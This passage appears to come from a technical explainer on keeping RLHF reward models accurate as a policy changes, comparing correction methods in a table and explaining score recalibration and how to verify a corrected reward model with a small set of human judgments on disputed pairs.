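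| Mutual-Taught | Answers from before and after a policy update | Covariate shift, if the update improved the answers | The policy has already overoptimized |
| SAVE | Many current answers per prompt, and a reward model that is already good | Uncertain scores on new answers | The reward model has a consistent bias |
| Rubrics from expert feedback | About 10 judgments to write a rubric, and hundreds to test it | Some errors early in training | The policy has optimized heavily against the reward model |
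| Fine-tuning on written expert judgments | Thousands of judgments of current answers | Covariate shift, and in principle target change | The expert is wrong or too slow |

Only the methods in the last two rows add new outside judgments, so only they can track a change in people's standards. Ye and Benton did not test this, because their expert's standards stayed the same. After such a change, engineers would also have to remove or relabel old judgments that contradict the new ones.

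Engineers can combine these corrections with pooled comparisons, policy resets or foresighted policy optimization.

If the audit finds that only calibration has worsened, dividing every score by a constant is enough. In the earlier example, the typical gap in scores grew from 1 to 3 while people's preferences stayed the same, so dividing by 3 restores the right probability. Engineers can estimate the divisor from a few hundred new comparisons. Division does not change the ranking, so it cannot repair lost accuracy. It also does not change the advantages in GRPO, which already divides by the standard deviation of the scores.

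Developers should check any correction against human judgment before training on it, especially one that used no new labels. This takes fewer judgments than a full audit, because people need to judge only the pairs that the old and new reward models rank differently, and software can find those pairs without labels. If the two models disagree on 20% of pairs and the new one is right on 62.5% of those, its overall accuracy is 5 points higher. About 120 judgments of the disputed pairs would detect this gain with the same reliability as the earlier audit.
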